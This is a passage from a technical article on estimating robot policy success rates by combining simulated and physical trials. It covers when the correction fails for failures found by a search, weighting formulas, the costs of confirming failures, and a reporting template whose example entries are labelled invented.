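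A simulator that is always too optimistic doesn't bias the result, because the paired trials correct for it. Abuelsamen's rule is to combine real and simulated scores only if the differences between paired scores vary less than the real scores themselves. If $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, this requires the correlation between them to be above $\sigma_f/(2\sigma_Y)$, or above 0.5 when the standard deviations are equal.

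Badithela and colleagues tried this with 60 paired trials and hundreds to thousands of extra simulations:

| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Robot trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, unfamiliar objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

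In the last row, π0 averaged 0.98 on the robot, so its scores varied little. The simulator's errors were larger than that variation, and more simulation didn't help.

Their savings also depend on substituting objects from a public library, used in the extra simulations, for the real objects and their copies used in the paired trials. With four starting positions, π0 scored 0.82 in simulation with the paired objects and 0.77 with the library objects. Using the library therefore lowers the estimate by about five points, which is correct only if its objects represent the objects of interest better than the paired ones do.

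A second robot test used MetaFine, a system for evaluating precise manipulation. *A Diagnostic Meta-Evaluation Framework for Fine-Grained Manipulation* (2026) reports three separate sets of 20 paired trials for each of two policies, with 1,000 extra simulations per policy. For π0.5, the robot trials alone gave success rates of 75%, 55% and 75%, and adding the simulation results gave estimates of 70%, 66% and 71%. The success rate over 300 separate robot trials was 65%. Adding the simulation results reduced the largest error from 10 points to 6 for π0.5, and from 5.3 to 3.3 for π0. Three sets are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but the combined estimates clearly varied less for π0.5.

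In Hickok's published counts, which include one simulated and one physical rollout per layout, the difference between the simulated and physical outcomes varied less than the physical outcomes alone for only two of the five policies, the coding agent and MolmoAct2. For the other three, adding simulation would have made the estimated success rate less precise, even though simulation ranked all five correctly. Averaging several simulated rollouts per layout, as Badithela and colleagues did, might have helped.

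*X4Val* (2026) removes the need for one-to-one pairs. It trains a network to predict real results from simulated ones and other data, including tests of earlier policies.

### Why the correction fails for failures found by a search

SureSim's correction is valid because the scenarios tried on the robot are chosen at random. If the engineer tries only simulated failures, every $f$ in the paired set is 0, so the correction can't be negative. The calculation then omits every scenario where the policy succeeded in simulation but would fail on the robot.

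Hickok's 225 pairs show how large the error can be. The policies succeeded in 56% of simulated rollouts and 35% of physical ones. Of the 99 rollouts that failed in simulation, ten succeeded on the robot. Someone who had tried only those 99 on the robot would have added 10 points to the simulated rate and estimated 66%, which is nearly twice the true rate and further from it than the uncorrected 56%.

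An engineer can still favor simulated failures, as long as simulated successes also have a chance of selection. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, divide each difference by the known probability $\pi_i$ of trying that scenario:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)\right]$$

where $\xi_i$ is 1 if the robot tried scenario $i$ and 0 if not. With Hickok's layouts, one could try each simulated failure with a probability of one half and each simulated success with a probability of one tenth. This would take about 62 physical trials instead of 225, and the estimate would be right on average. It would also be noisy, because each simulated success that failed on the robot would count ten times. If successes have no chance of selection, no weight can make up for the missing trials.

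All of these formulas estimate an average over a defined set of scenarios, so they can't replace repeated trials with one particular tapered mug.

### Using failures that nobody has confirmed

Most candidate failures will never be tested on the robot, but they can still be useful. Liao and colleagues note that a map of a policy's performance shows where to collect more demonstrations, and a list of simulated failures can do the same. Several of the retraining experiments described earlier improved real performance without anyone confirming the individual failures first.

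Checking first isn't always worth the money. Let $d$ be the cost of collecting demonstrations for one candidate, $c$ the cost of checking it on the robot, and $r$ the reproduction rate. Each real weakness costs $d/r$ to address without a check and $c/r + d$ with one. Skipping the check is cheaper if $d$ is below $c/(1-r)$, or about 1.1 times the cost of the check at a 10% reproduction rate. The same reasoning applies to harmless design changes, such as softer finger pads.

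Training on simulated failures may not improve a policy, however. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) re-ran failures to produce verified examples of recovery and trained a policy on those examples. On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 15 of 30 trials, compared with 12 and 11 for two other methods, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training can also teach a policy to avoid an error that exists only in the simulator, for example by placing cans unnecessarily slowly so that the physics engine doesn't eject them.

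Reporting an unconfirmed failure as a defect in the robot is harder to justify. At a reproduction rate of 10%, nine out of ten such reports would be false. A customer might reject a sound robot, or an engineer might spend weeks repairing a policy when the fault is in the simulator. Describing the failure as "fails in simulation, not tried on hardware" is accurate, and is enough reason for a precaution if the possible harm is serious.

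### A reporting template

*RoboFACTS* (2026), a framework for designing robot experiments, includes an index that lists which test conditions have evidence only from simulation. A report on a failure search should list such conditions too. It should also give trial counts, initial conditions, success criteria, uncertainty and failure modes. According to *Physical AI*, Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that robot studies often report these details inadequately.

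The example entries below are invented. Lift uses only the first trial of each candidate, not the stricter confirmation test, so that it compares like with like.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and robot | Version and settings of the policy, model of the arm, gripper and cameras |
| Search | 5,000 rollouts, varying object shape, mass and position, scored by lowest success rate |
| Failure criterion | Mug not standing on the shelf after 60 seconds, in simulation and on the robot |
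| Candidates | 50 found, 30 rejected by screening, 20 accepted |
| Tried on the robot | 12 of the 20 accepted, chosen at random |
| Test | Paired trials against a matched control, with the error limit and stopping rule fixed in advance |
| Confirmed | 4 of 12 (33%, 95% interval 10% to 65%), with counts for all 12 in an appendix |
| Base failure rate | 6 of 60 ordinary trials (10%, interval 4% to 21%) |
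| Lift | 4.2 (5 of 12 first trials failed, compared with 6 of 60) |
| Rejected candidates tried | 10 of 30, chosen at random and tried once each, 1 failed |
| Distinct and new | 3 distinct failures, 1 already known, 2 new |
| Severity | One new failure breaks a mug, the other drops a plastic cup |
| Known mismatches | Friction measured to within 0.02, real table slightly darker than the simulated one |
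| Evidence only from simulation | 28 candidates |
| Cost | 67 staff hours at $60 and $92 of computing, $4,112 in total, including 300 physical trials |
| Yield | One new confirmed failure per $2,056 |
| Frequency in use | Not estimated |
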